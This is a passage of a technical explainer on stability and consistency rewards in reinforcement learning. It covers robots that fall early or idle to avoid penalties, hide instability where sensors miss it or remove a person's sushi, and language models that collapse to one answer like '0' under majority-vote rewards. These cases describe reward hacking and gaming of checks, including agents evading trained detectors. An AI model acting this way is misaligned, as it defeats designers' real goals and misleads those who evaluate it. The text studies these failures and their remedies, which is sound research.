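A fall that ends the episode also ends the penalties. Suppose an untrained robot flails about, getting no task reward and a penalty of 0.5 per step. With γ = 0.99, the total discounted penalty is 0.5 / (1 − 0.99) = 50 if it flails forever but only 0.5 if it falls at the first step, so the robot learns to fall. Berseth and colleagues saw the same incentive in video games, where their agents lost or died as soon as they could.

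A common remedy is a survival bonus, a fixed reward for every step before the episode ends. With a bonus of 0.6, each step of flailing earns a net 0.1, so continuing forever is worth 10 and the incentive to fall disappears. But the bonus has a side effect. The table adds a walk that earns 0.6 per step from the task, incurs the same penalty of 0.5, and has a 1 per cent chance of falling at each step. Standing still earns no task reward and incurs no penalty.

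| Policy | Return without bonus | Return with a bonus of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall at the first step | −0.5 | 0.1 |
| Flail forever | −50 | 10 |
| Walk, with a 1 per cent risk of falling per step | 5.0 | 35.2 |
| Stand still forever | 0 | 60 |

Without the bonus, the risky walk is the best of the four. With it, standing still is best by a wide margin. If the robot falls after T steps, the bonuses add up to

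0.6 × (1 + γ + … + γ^(T−1)) = 60 − 60γ^T

The 60 is the same for every policy, so the bonus is equivalent to a penalty of 60 for falling, discounted according to when the fall happens. Only a walking robot risks this penalty, so in this example walking earns a higher return than standing only if the robot falls less than about once in 600 steps. Few robots manage that while they are still learning.

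Agents can also exploit a survival bonus. In a variant of River Raid, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for keeping a plane alive as long as possible while shooting as little as possible. Some agents found a bug that halted the plane at the start of the level while the game continued, so they kept collecting reward without moving.

Letting the episode continue after a fall is safer, as Berseth and colleagues did when they repeated the humanoid experiments. The robot can then get up or lie there, but falling doesn't end the episode early. Lying down becomes another way of staying idle, which the designer can account for when setting the stability reward's weight. If the episode has to end, for example because a fall would damage the robot, raising the task reward does less harm than adding a survival bonus, because the robot can't earn the task reward just by standing.

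If episodes get shorter while the return rises, the agent is probably terminating them early to avoid penalties. If episodes get longer while the task reward per step falls, the agent may be acting cautiously to keep collecting a survival bonus.

### Moving the instability out of sight

A stability term covers only the variables the designer included. If the term measures torso tilt, a robot can keep its torso level by swinging its arms and legs wildly. Its score improves even though its body as a whole is no steadier.

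Pan and colleagues' third type of error works this way. They give the example of a city that monitors traffic speed only on its highways and so pushes congestion onto local streets. When they tested a proxy that measured speed only near the highway merge, larger neural networks exploited it and the true reward dropped suddenly.

A stability penalty can also miss instability that occurs between measurements. For example, a tremor that reverses the motor command at every step normally incurs a large action-rate penalty. If the designer saves time by comparing only every second command, the compared commands are identical and the penalty is zero, so the agent has no incentive to remove the tremor.

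When the stability reward depends on a sensor, the agent can increase the reward by changing what the sensor picks up. Skalse and colleagues mention a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but placed itself between the object and the camera in a way that produced a mistakenly high reward from its reward model. A robot rewarded for predictable camera images could face a blank wall. Berseth and colleagues note that including or excluding a type of observation strongly influences what a surprise-minimising agent does. They see this as a possible way to specify tasks, but a poor choice of observations can just as easily misspecify them.

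A designer can detect hidden instability by comparing the stability reward with measurements it doesn't include, such as the Lyapunov exponent of the full simulated state, readings from a joint or sensor that the reward leaves out, or the same penalty computed at a higher sampling rate. If the reward improves and these measurements don't, the policy has only moved the instability to where the reward doesn't measure it.

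### Holding the surroundings still

A stability term that covers the agent's surroundings gives the agent a reason to control them. Sometimes the designer wants this, as when Jarne Ornia and colleagues' agent switched off moving obstacles before crossing a room. In the shooting-gallery game Carnival, Berseth and colleagues' agent lowered its surprise by reducing the number of moving objects. The same incentive is a problem if some of the moving objects are people.

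*Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) describes a small grid world in which a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry person, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent has to get to a goal square. It can go around the belt or step onto it and knock the sushi off, and both routes take the same number of steps.

The agent's reward is the task reward minus β times a measure of how far the world has departed from a baseline state. If the baseline is the starting state, a person eating the sushi counts as an irreversible departure, so the agent can avoid the penalty by taking the sushi away. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects* reports this interference for two measures of departure when the baseline was the starting state. It reports no interference with the other baselines.

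Because the two routes earn the same task reward, even a tiny β decides between them. Keeping β so small that it only breaks ties protects the task, but it doesn't protect anything the task reward leaves out, such as the person's meal.

Krakovna and colleagues address this by changing the baseline. One alternative is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. The person would have eaten the sushi in that case too, so the agent gains nothing by saving it. However, this baseline can lead the agent to undo its own work. In a second grid world, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it breaks. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt.

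To prevent that, the method in the 2018 paper compares the world with what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action. The agent then receives one penalty for each change, at the step when it makes the change. On its own, this stepwise baseline misses delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks a few steps after the agent puts it on the belt, so the method also simulates how both states would develop if the agent did nothing further.

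Even with that addition, some delayed effects escape the penalty. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that must open a door to leave the house. If the agent leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The stepwise method penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door and not afterwards, so the agent has no reason to close the door. The 2020 paper therefore recommends the baseline that starts from the beginning of the episode. In a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, Flo describes the choice as a tradeoff between penalising delayed effects and avoiding the incentive to undo things.

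The 2020 method also caps the added reward at what an idle agent would have earned. A designer can't copy this directly for a stability term, because it makes idling optimal for the added reward by construction, and a limp robot would get the highest possible stability score. But the cap could apply to the surroundings alone:

r_stab = S_body(s) + min(S_surroundings(s), S_surroundings(s′))

Here S is a stability score, s is the current state, and s′ is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. Suppose the surroundings score −1 when the person eats the sushi and 0 when nothing changes. An agent that takes the sushi away would score 0, but the cap holds its score at −1, so it gains nothing. Subtracting the idle agent's score instead wouldn't remove the incentive to interfere, because it changes every policy's total by the same amount.

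This split is only a suggestion. It needs a simulator that can run the idle world alongside the real one, and Krakovna and colleagues tested their own methods only in grid worlds.

They also provide a test for interference, which is to set the task reward to zero and check whether any policy earns more of the added reward than doing nothing does. For a stability term, finding such a policy isn't always a problem, because a robot that actively balances should earn more than a limp one. The designer has to check where the extra reward comes from. The term rewards interference if the extra reward comes from the surroundings and the robot gets it by blocking, removing or switching off things it should leave alone.

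### Can a stability term prevent reward hacking?

Berseth and colleagues suggest that a reward for familiar states might instead discourage reward hacking, because hacked behaviour is often strange. They propose this as future work and don't test it.

Standard SMiRL rewards familiar states, but its model of what is familiar starts afresh in each episode. If a robot exploits its reward from the first step, the exploit soon counts as familiar. Familiarity can protect the task only if it is measured against behaviour that the designer already trusts.

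Laidlaw and colleagues tested a penalty of that kind. They compare occupancy measures, which record how much time a policy spends in each state and which actions it takes there, with later steps counting for less. If μ is the occupancy of the new policy and μ_base that of the base policy, the penalty is based on

χ² = average of (μ / μ_base − 1)

where the average is over the states and actions of the new policy. Suppose the base policy lies on the floor 0.1 per cent of the time and the new one lies there half of the time. Counting only whether the robot is on the floor, χ² is about 249. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure of the difference between two distributions, is only about 2.8. The χ² penalty is therefore much harsher on behaviour that the base policy almost never shows.

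They also prove a guarantee. Let r be the correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy, and measure each improvement over the base policy in standard deviations of that reward. Then

true improvement ≥ (1/r) × (proxy improvement − √((1 − r²) · χ²))

With r = 0.8, a proxy improvement of 1 and χ² = 1, the true reward improves by at least (1 − 0.6) / 0.8 = 0.5. If χ² rises to 4, the bound falls to −0.25, so the true reward may have decreased.

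The experiments used three of Pan and colleagues' problems and a grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes but can make them all appear watered by standing in a sprinkler. The table gives the true reward (higher is better).

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 |
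| Proxy, χ² penalty on actions only | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, the agents hacked the proxy in every problem. With a penalty on states and actions, they avoided this and improved on the base policy in every problem. A penalty on actions alone failed in the pandemic and glucose problems. In the glucose problem, a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step looks almost the same as the base policy, but the differences accumulate until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. A robot that leans a little further at each step could similarly drift away from a safe gait.

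The results are impressive, but they slightly overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Laidlaw and colleagues report each method at the weight that achieved the highest true reward. A designer may not be able to measure the true reward. The theory gives a recommended weight, but calculating it requires knowing r.

The safeguard also depends on the base policy. The guarantee fails if the new policy enters states that the base policy never visits, so the method can't safely discover a very different strategy. In the pandemic problem, the penalised agent closed only about a tenth of the gap between the base policy and an agent trained on the true reward. A bad base policy is a bigger problem, because staying close to it preserves its faults. PPO's losses under GIFT probably have a similar cause.

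For a walking robot, the penalty might discourage stable gaits. Suppose a chaotic base gait spreads its time evenly over a range of poses, and a steadier gait spreads its time evenly over a tenth of that range. Then χ² is 10 − 1 = 9, although the base gait already includes every pose in the steadier one. A perfectly regular gait repeats a very narrow set of poses, so its χ² is enormous. To avoid this, a designer would have to compare coarse features, such as torso height and speed, instead of exact poses.

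A penalty for leaving trusted states can prevent reward hacking, but a designer can't rely on a general reward for stability to do so, because a robot lying on the floor is also stable.

### An audit

Because theory rarely guarantees that a stability term is safe, Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. The same advice applies to hand-written stability terms. An audit compares the policy trained on the combined reward with a policy trained on the task reward alone, a policy trained on the stability term alone, and several policies that do nothing.

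1. Run every policy from the same starting states, in episodes of fixed length, so that none of them benefits from falling early.
2. Record the task return and the stability score separately. The combined reward can't show which of the two an agent has given up.
3. Measure the maximal Lyapunov exponent over the full state, including variables that the stability term leaves out.
4. Push the robot at random moments, in several directions and with several strengths. Count a recovery only if the robot is soon working again at a set fraction of the task-only policy's normal rate.

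The definition of recovery in the last step matters because if it meant returning to the previous behaviour, a robot lying on the floor would count as recovering from every push.

Here are invented results for the walker. The penalty is the average per step, and each policy received 100 pushes.

| Policy | Task return (of 1,000) | Stability penalty | Exponent per step | Recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
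| Task only | 900 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 60 |
| Combined A, β = 0.5 | 885 | 0.30 | 0.02 | 84 |
| Combined B, β = 0.5 | 870 | 0.12 | 0.15 | 58 |
| Combined C, β = 2 | 230 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Stability only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Standing still | 200 | 0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| Lying down | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Policy A is a success. Compared with the task-only policy, it scores 15 points lower on task return, but its exponent is much lower and it recovers from 24 more pushes. With 100 pushes per policy, a difference of less than about 14 could easily be chance, so the improvement in recovery is probably real.

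Policy B has the better stability score, but its exponent is unchanged and it recovers no more often than the task-only policy. Its penalty is lower even though it is no steadier. At β = 0.5, B still has a higher total reward over 1,000 steps (870 − 60 = 810) than A (885 − 150 = 735), so more training would tend to turn A into B. The designer should find out which movements the stability term doesn't measure and add them before training again.

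Policy C is idling, since all its figures are close to those of standing still. Walking would still earn more than idling, because at β = 2 policy A would total 285 and C totals only 170. Training failed to find the walk, so starting from a policy that can already walk is worth trying before lowering the weight.

The stability-only policy has learned to lie down, which means that the stability term never supports the task by itself. If this policy had beaten the idle policies, the designer would need to watch it to see whether it was balancing or interfering with its surroundings. Recordings of the other policies are also worth watching, because a person may notice an odd gait that the table doesn't measure.

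An automatic comparison with a trusted policy can help when there are too many runs to watch. Pan and colleagues tested three detectors that measure how far a policy's actions differ from those of a trusted policy. They judged each detector by the chance that it gives a problematic policy a higher score than an acceptable one, which would be 50 per cent for guessing. The detector that did best on the COVID problem reached 88 per cent there but 57 per cent on one of the traffic problems. Each detector fell below 60 per cent on at least one problem, so a clean result from one detector is weak evidence that a policy is acceptable.

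Because exploits can appear suddenly, the designer should repeat the audit on policies saved at different stages of training, and after any change to the network, the training time or the controller. The designer should also keep the audit's measures out of the reward. Pan and colleagues warn that an agent trained against a detector will look for ways around it, and the same applies to an agent trained against an exponent or a standard set of pushes. Even picking the best of many policies by their audit results favours those that happen to suit the test, so the designer should test the final choice with pushes that were not used on any earlier policy.

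## Consistency rewards in training language models

A language model can exploit a reward for consistency by giving the same answer to every question. This happened in several experiments, often after the reward had first improved the model's performance in mathematics.

### What "consistent" means for a language model

When a language model learns to reason, its state is the text so far, an action is the next token (a piece of text), and a trajectory is a chain of reasoning that ends in a final answer. The usual task reward is 1 if the final answer matches a checked answer and 0 if it doesn't. Checked answers are expensive, so researchers have looked for rewards computed from the model's own output. One such reward is for agreement between samples, when the model reaches the same answer on several attempts at a question. Another is for consistency along a single chain, when the model already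 favours its eventual answer partway through.

Agreement between samples measures how concentrated the model's answers are, because the samples differ only in that the model picks its tokens partly at random. Neither reward measures stability in the physical sense, since nobody disturbs the model to see whether the disturbance dies out. The most similar of the earlier rewards is surprise minimisation, which also favours low entropy.

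### Majority agreement

Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, treat the model's most common answer as if it were correct. If the model gives answers y₁ to y_N and ŷ is the most frequent of them, the reward is

r_i = 1 if y_i = ŷ, and 0 otherwise

They took 64 samples per question for the vote and trained on 32 of them, using this reward alone and no checked answers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after training on two school mathematics competitions (AIME and AMC), a broader mathematics test (MATH-500) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA).

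| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |

These gains are large, but each model trained, without seeing the answers, on the same questions used to test it. The scores therefore aren't comparable with ordinary test results. However, Zuo and colleagues found that training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on one benchmark also raised its scores on the others.

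Some of the improvement probably came from tidier answers. Before training, the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B got 25.9 per cent of the easiest MATH-500 questions right, compared with 36.3 per cent of those of medium difficulty. Its answers to the easiest questions averaged 2,339 tokens, with a limit of 3,072, so they may often have rambled until they reached the limit. After training, it got 71.2 per cent of those questions right, with answers about a quarter as long.

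The method can help even when the majority vote is wrong. At the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was correct for only 37 per cent of questions, but 92 per cent of the individual rewards were correct. The wrong answers were scattered, so most of them didn't match the wrong majority and rightly earned 0. However, these rewards were only slightly more accurate than a reward that was always 0. The model was right 12.9 per cent of the time, so always giving 0 would have been correct for about 87 per cent of its answers, but would have taught it nothing.

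### Consistency along a chain

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, introduced CoVo, which also looks at the reasoning before the answer. They split each chain into T steps. Before each step, they measure how far the text so far, s_i, is from each candidate answer y that the samples produced:

d(s_i, y) = −(average log-probability of the tokens of y, given s_i)

For example, if the model gives a one-token answer a probability of 0.5 at that point, the distance is 0.69. At a probability of 0.1, it is 2.30. Two numbers then describe the chain:

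- consistency is the fraction of steps at which the chain's own final answer is the closest candidate
- volatility is the position of the last step at which another answer was closer, divided by T

Suppose a chain has ten steps, numbered 0 to 9, and another answer is closer at steps 0, 1 and 4. Its consistency is 0.7 and its volatility is 0.4. Volatility does separate good chains from bad ones on MATH-500, where it averaged 0.27 for correct answers and 0.82 for incorrect ones.

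To turn the two numbers into a reward, Zhang and colleagues draw an arrow for each chain, with the consistency as its length and the volatility as its angle. They add up the arrows of all G chains that reach the same answer, and every chain in that group earns

r = (1/G) × length of Σ Con_i · (cos Vol_i, sin Vol_i)

The printed formula for this reward penalises differences in volatility within a group, not volatility itself. It therefore doesn't always match the authors' description of a reward that rises with consistency and falls with volatility, as the simpler average of Con − Vol does. For example, two ten-step chains that each have a consistency of 0.9, with volatilities of 0.1 and 0.9, earn a reward of 0.83. If the steadier chain becomes as volatile as the other, their arrows line up and the reward rises to 0.90, whereas the simple average would fall from 0.4 to 0.

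CoVo also adds a curiosity bonus for unlikely reasoning steps, so that the samples stay varied enough to compare. It uses no checked answers. Zhang and colleagues trained three models on a separate set of mathematics questions and tested them on seven benchmarks. These are the percentages of correct answers on MATH-500, with GRPO, a standard training algorithm, for comparison:

| Model | Before training | TTRL | CoVo | GRPO with checked answers |
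|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 47.0 | 51.0 | 51.2 | 51.8 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 63.6 | 67.8 | 68.2 | 67.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.4 | 78.2 | 78.4 | 78.2 |

CoVo did about as well as training with checked answers, but it beat TTRL by only 0.2 to 0.4 points, or one or two questions out of 500. The curiosity bonus didn't clearly help on this test, since Llama scored 51.6 without it. The better argument for CoVo is that its reward stayed accurate during training, while the majority reward's accuracy collapsed.

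CoVo can still be exploited in the same way. If every sample gives the same answer, no step can be closer to a different answer, so consistency is 1 and volatility is 0, however bad the reasoning is. Only the curiosity bonus discourages the model from giving the same answer every time.

### Eight identical answers

GRPO compares each sample's reward with the rest of its group. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training pushes the model towards that sample:

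advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose the model answers a question eight times and the correct answer is 12. The table shows the majority reward at three stages of a collapse.

| Eight samples | Average reward | Accuracy | Advantage of "12" | Advantage of "0" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five say 12, three give different wrong answers | 0.625 | 62.5% | +0.77 | – |
| One says 12, seven say 0 | 0.875 | 12.5% | −2.65 | +0.38 |
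| All eight say 0 | 1 | 0% | – | 0 |

In the first row, the reward works as intended. In the second, the model gets a higher average reward for worse answers, and training strongly pushes it away from the only correct answer. In the third, the reward is at its maximum. A model that always answers 0 gets this maximum reward for agreement on every question, although it is right only when the correct answer is 0.

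The model is also stuck in the third row. All eight rewards equal their average, so every advantage is zero and the reward doesn't change the model. Switching to checked answers wouldn't help, because all eight samples would earn 0 and the advantages would still be zero. In the second row, checked answers would give the correct sample an advantage of +2.65, so it matters a great deal whether the designer switches before the last correct sample disappears.

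### When accuracy fell and the reward rose

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority agreement as the only reward. When they trained it on DAPO, a set of 17,398 difficult mathematics problems, its accuracy on other tests at first rose as fast as it did when training used checked answers. Accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps of 16 questions each, before the model had seen 60 per cent of the problems. It then fell steeply, while the reward suddenly jumped. By step 1,200, the model was writing incoherent text followed by the answer 1, whatever the question.

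At its peak, the model had roughly doubled its accuracy and reached 75 per cent of the final performance of training with checked answers. On an easier set of 12,000 problems, it matched the performance of training with checked answers, but it also collapsed when training went beyond two passes through the data. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO.

Follow-up papers in 2026 found the same failure elsewhere. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* describes a Qwen2.5-3B model trained on science questions that, by step 846, gave 0 as its final answer and earned the full reward. Asked how to prepare a sugar solution, it correctly calculated that 68.4 grams were needed, then answered 0. The model could evidently still do the calculation, but the reward depended only on the final answer.

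Related rewards fail in a similar way. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested three rewards for confidence rather than majority voting. These rewards are higher when the model concentrates its probability on fewer tokens. The accuracy of most base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, rose for about 20 steps and then fell, sometimes below where it started. Only Qwen2.5-Math kept improving. Models already trained to follow instructions gained little.

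Their results for Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500 suggest that the early gain wasn't better reasoning.

| Training step | Correct, in the right format | Correct, in the wrong format | All correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

By step 20, the model had learned to present its answers properly, but it solved no more problems than before. By step 40, it solved fewer. The paper gives the total solved at step 40 as 235, but its breakdown adds up to 261, and 235 is the number of wrong answers. Zhang and colleagues link the decline to less frequent use of words such as "but" and "wait", which signal that the model is reconsidering.

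### Why one answer spreads to every question

If training on one question did not affect the model's answers to others, rewarding agreement with the majority would do limited harm. The model would settle on its most common answer to each question, and its accuracy would match that of its initial majority votes. Zuo and colleagues observed better results than this on AMC, where single answers from a trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B were more than 20 points more accurate than the untrained model's majority votes. Shafayat and colleagues observed much worse ones.

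Both results make sense if training on one question changes the answers to others. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) attributes the collapse to this coupling. An update that makes "0" more likely on one question makes it slightly more likely on the rest, where it can start to win votes. Removing the direction the updates share prevented the collapse entirely, and restoring it made the collapse return. The collapse was worse with more training questions and with base models whose output had higher entropy.

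TTRL may have done well where Shafayat and colleagues' longer runs failed because its test sets were small. When Shafayat and colleagues trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024, the model came to give the same answer each time to almost every question, but its accuracy stayed high. They suggest that its answers to all 30 quickly became consistent, which left it nothing more to learn from. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) also concludes that small datasets prevent collapse. But *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is still unsettled when training without labels works, and cites findings that some gains come from spurious rewards or from test questions that were already in the model's training data.

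### Remedies

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies on DAPO.

The simplest remedy is early stopping. They held out 1 per cent of the problems, about 174, with checked answers, and kept the copy of the model that did best on them. Accuracy peaked at nearly the same step on every test, so this copy was close to the best on all of them. Early stopping doesn't fix the reward, but it takes little extra work and needs few checked answers.

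They also took the majority answers from the original model and kept them fixed throughout training. A constant answer then earns reward only on questions where the original model's majority answer was the same. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to the peak reached with continually updated votes. The fixed answers can't improve as the model does, but this seems to have done little harm in this experiment.

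The third remedy was to train only on the easiest third of the problems. They can be selected by how strongly the original model's samples agree, which requires no checked answers and worked about as well as selecting them by accuracy. The model did not collapse in three passes through this subset, and it was about as accurate as a model trained with checked answers on all of DAPO. But the average reward soon reached about 0.9, which left the model little to gain by exploiting the reward, and Shafayat and colleagues warn that longer training could still end in collapse.

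Other researchers have changed how the vote works. *Co-rewarding* (2025) also uses reworded questions. On three Qwen models, the accuracy of ordinary majority votes dropped sharply during training, while that of votes under this method stayed stable. *Dual Consensus* (2026) uses a two-stage vote, and *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only if the agreement is strong. These methods should help against a weak or mistaken majority, but a model that always answers 0 produces a unanimous vote under any wording and passes any threshold. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead checks answers with an external tool, which can contradict a unanimous vote.

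Shafayat and colleagues suggest mixing in questions with checked answers but leave this for future work. To illustrate the possible effect with invented numbers, suppose the model is right half the time, agrees with its own majority answer 60 per cent of the time, and has a correct majority answer on 60 per cent of questions. Training rewards correct answers on the checked questions and agreement with the majority on the rest.

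| Behaviour | Average reward, no checked questions | 10% checked | 50% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current model | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| Always answers 0 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Always gives its majority answer to each question | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

Without checked questions, a constant answer earns as much as the model's best answer to each question. Even a few checked questions make the best answers earn more. But when only 10 per cent of questions are checked, a constant answer still earns far more than the current model does, so training could move towards it if it is easier to learn. When 50 per cent are checked, it earns less than the current model. A designer with few checked questions could get the same effect by giving them more weight, but would have to include them from the start, because they can't correct a model whose samples are already all the same.
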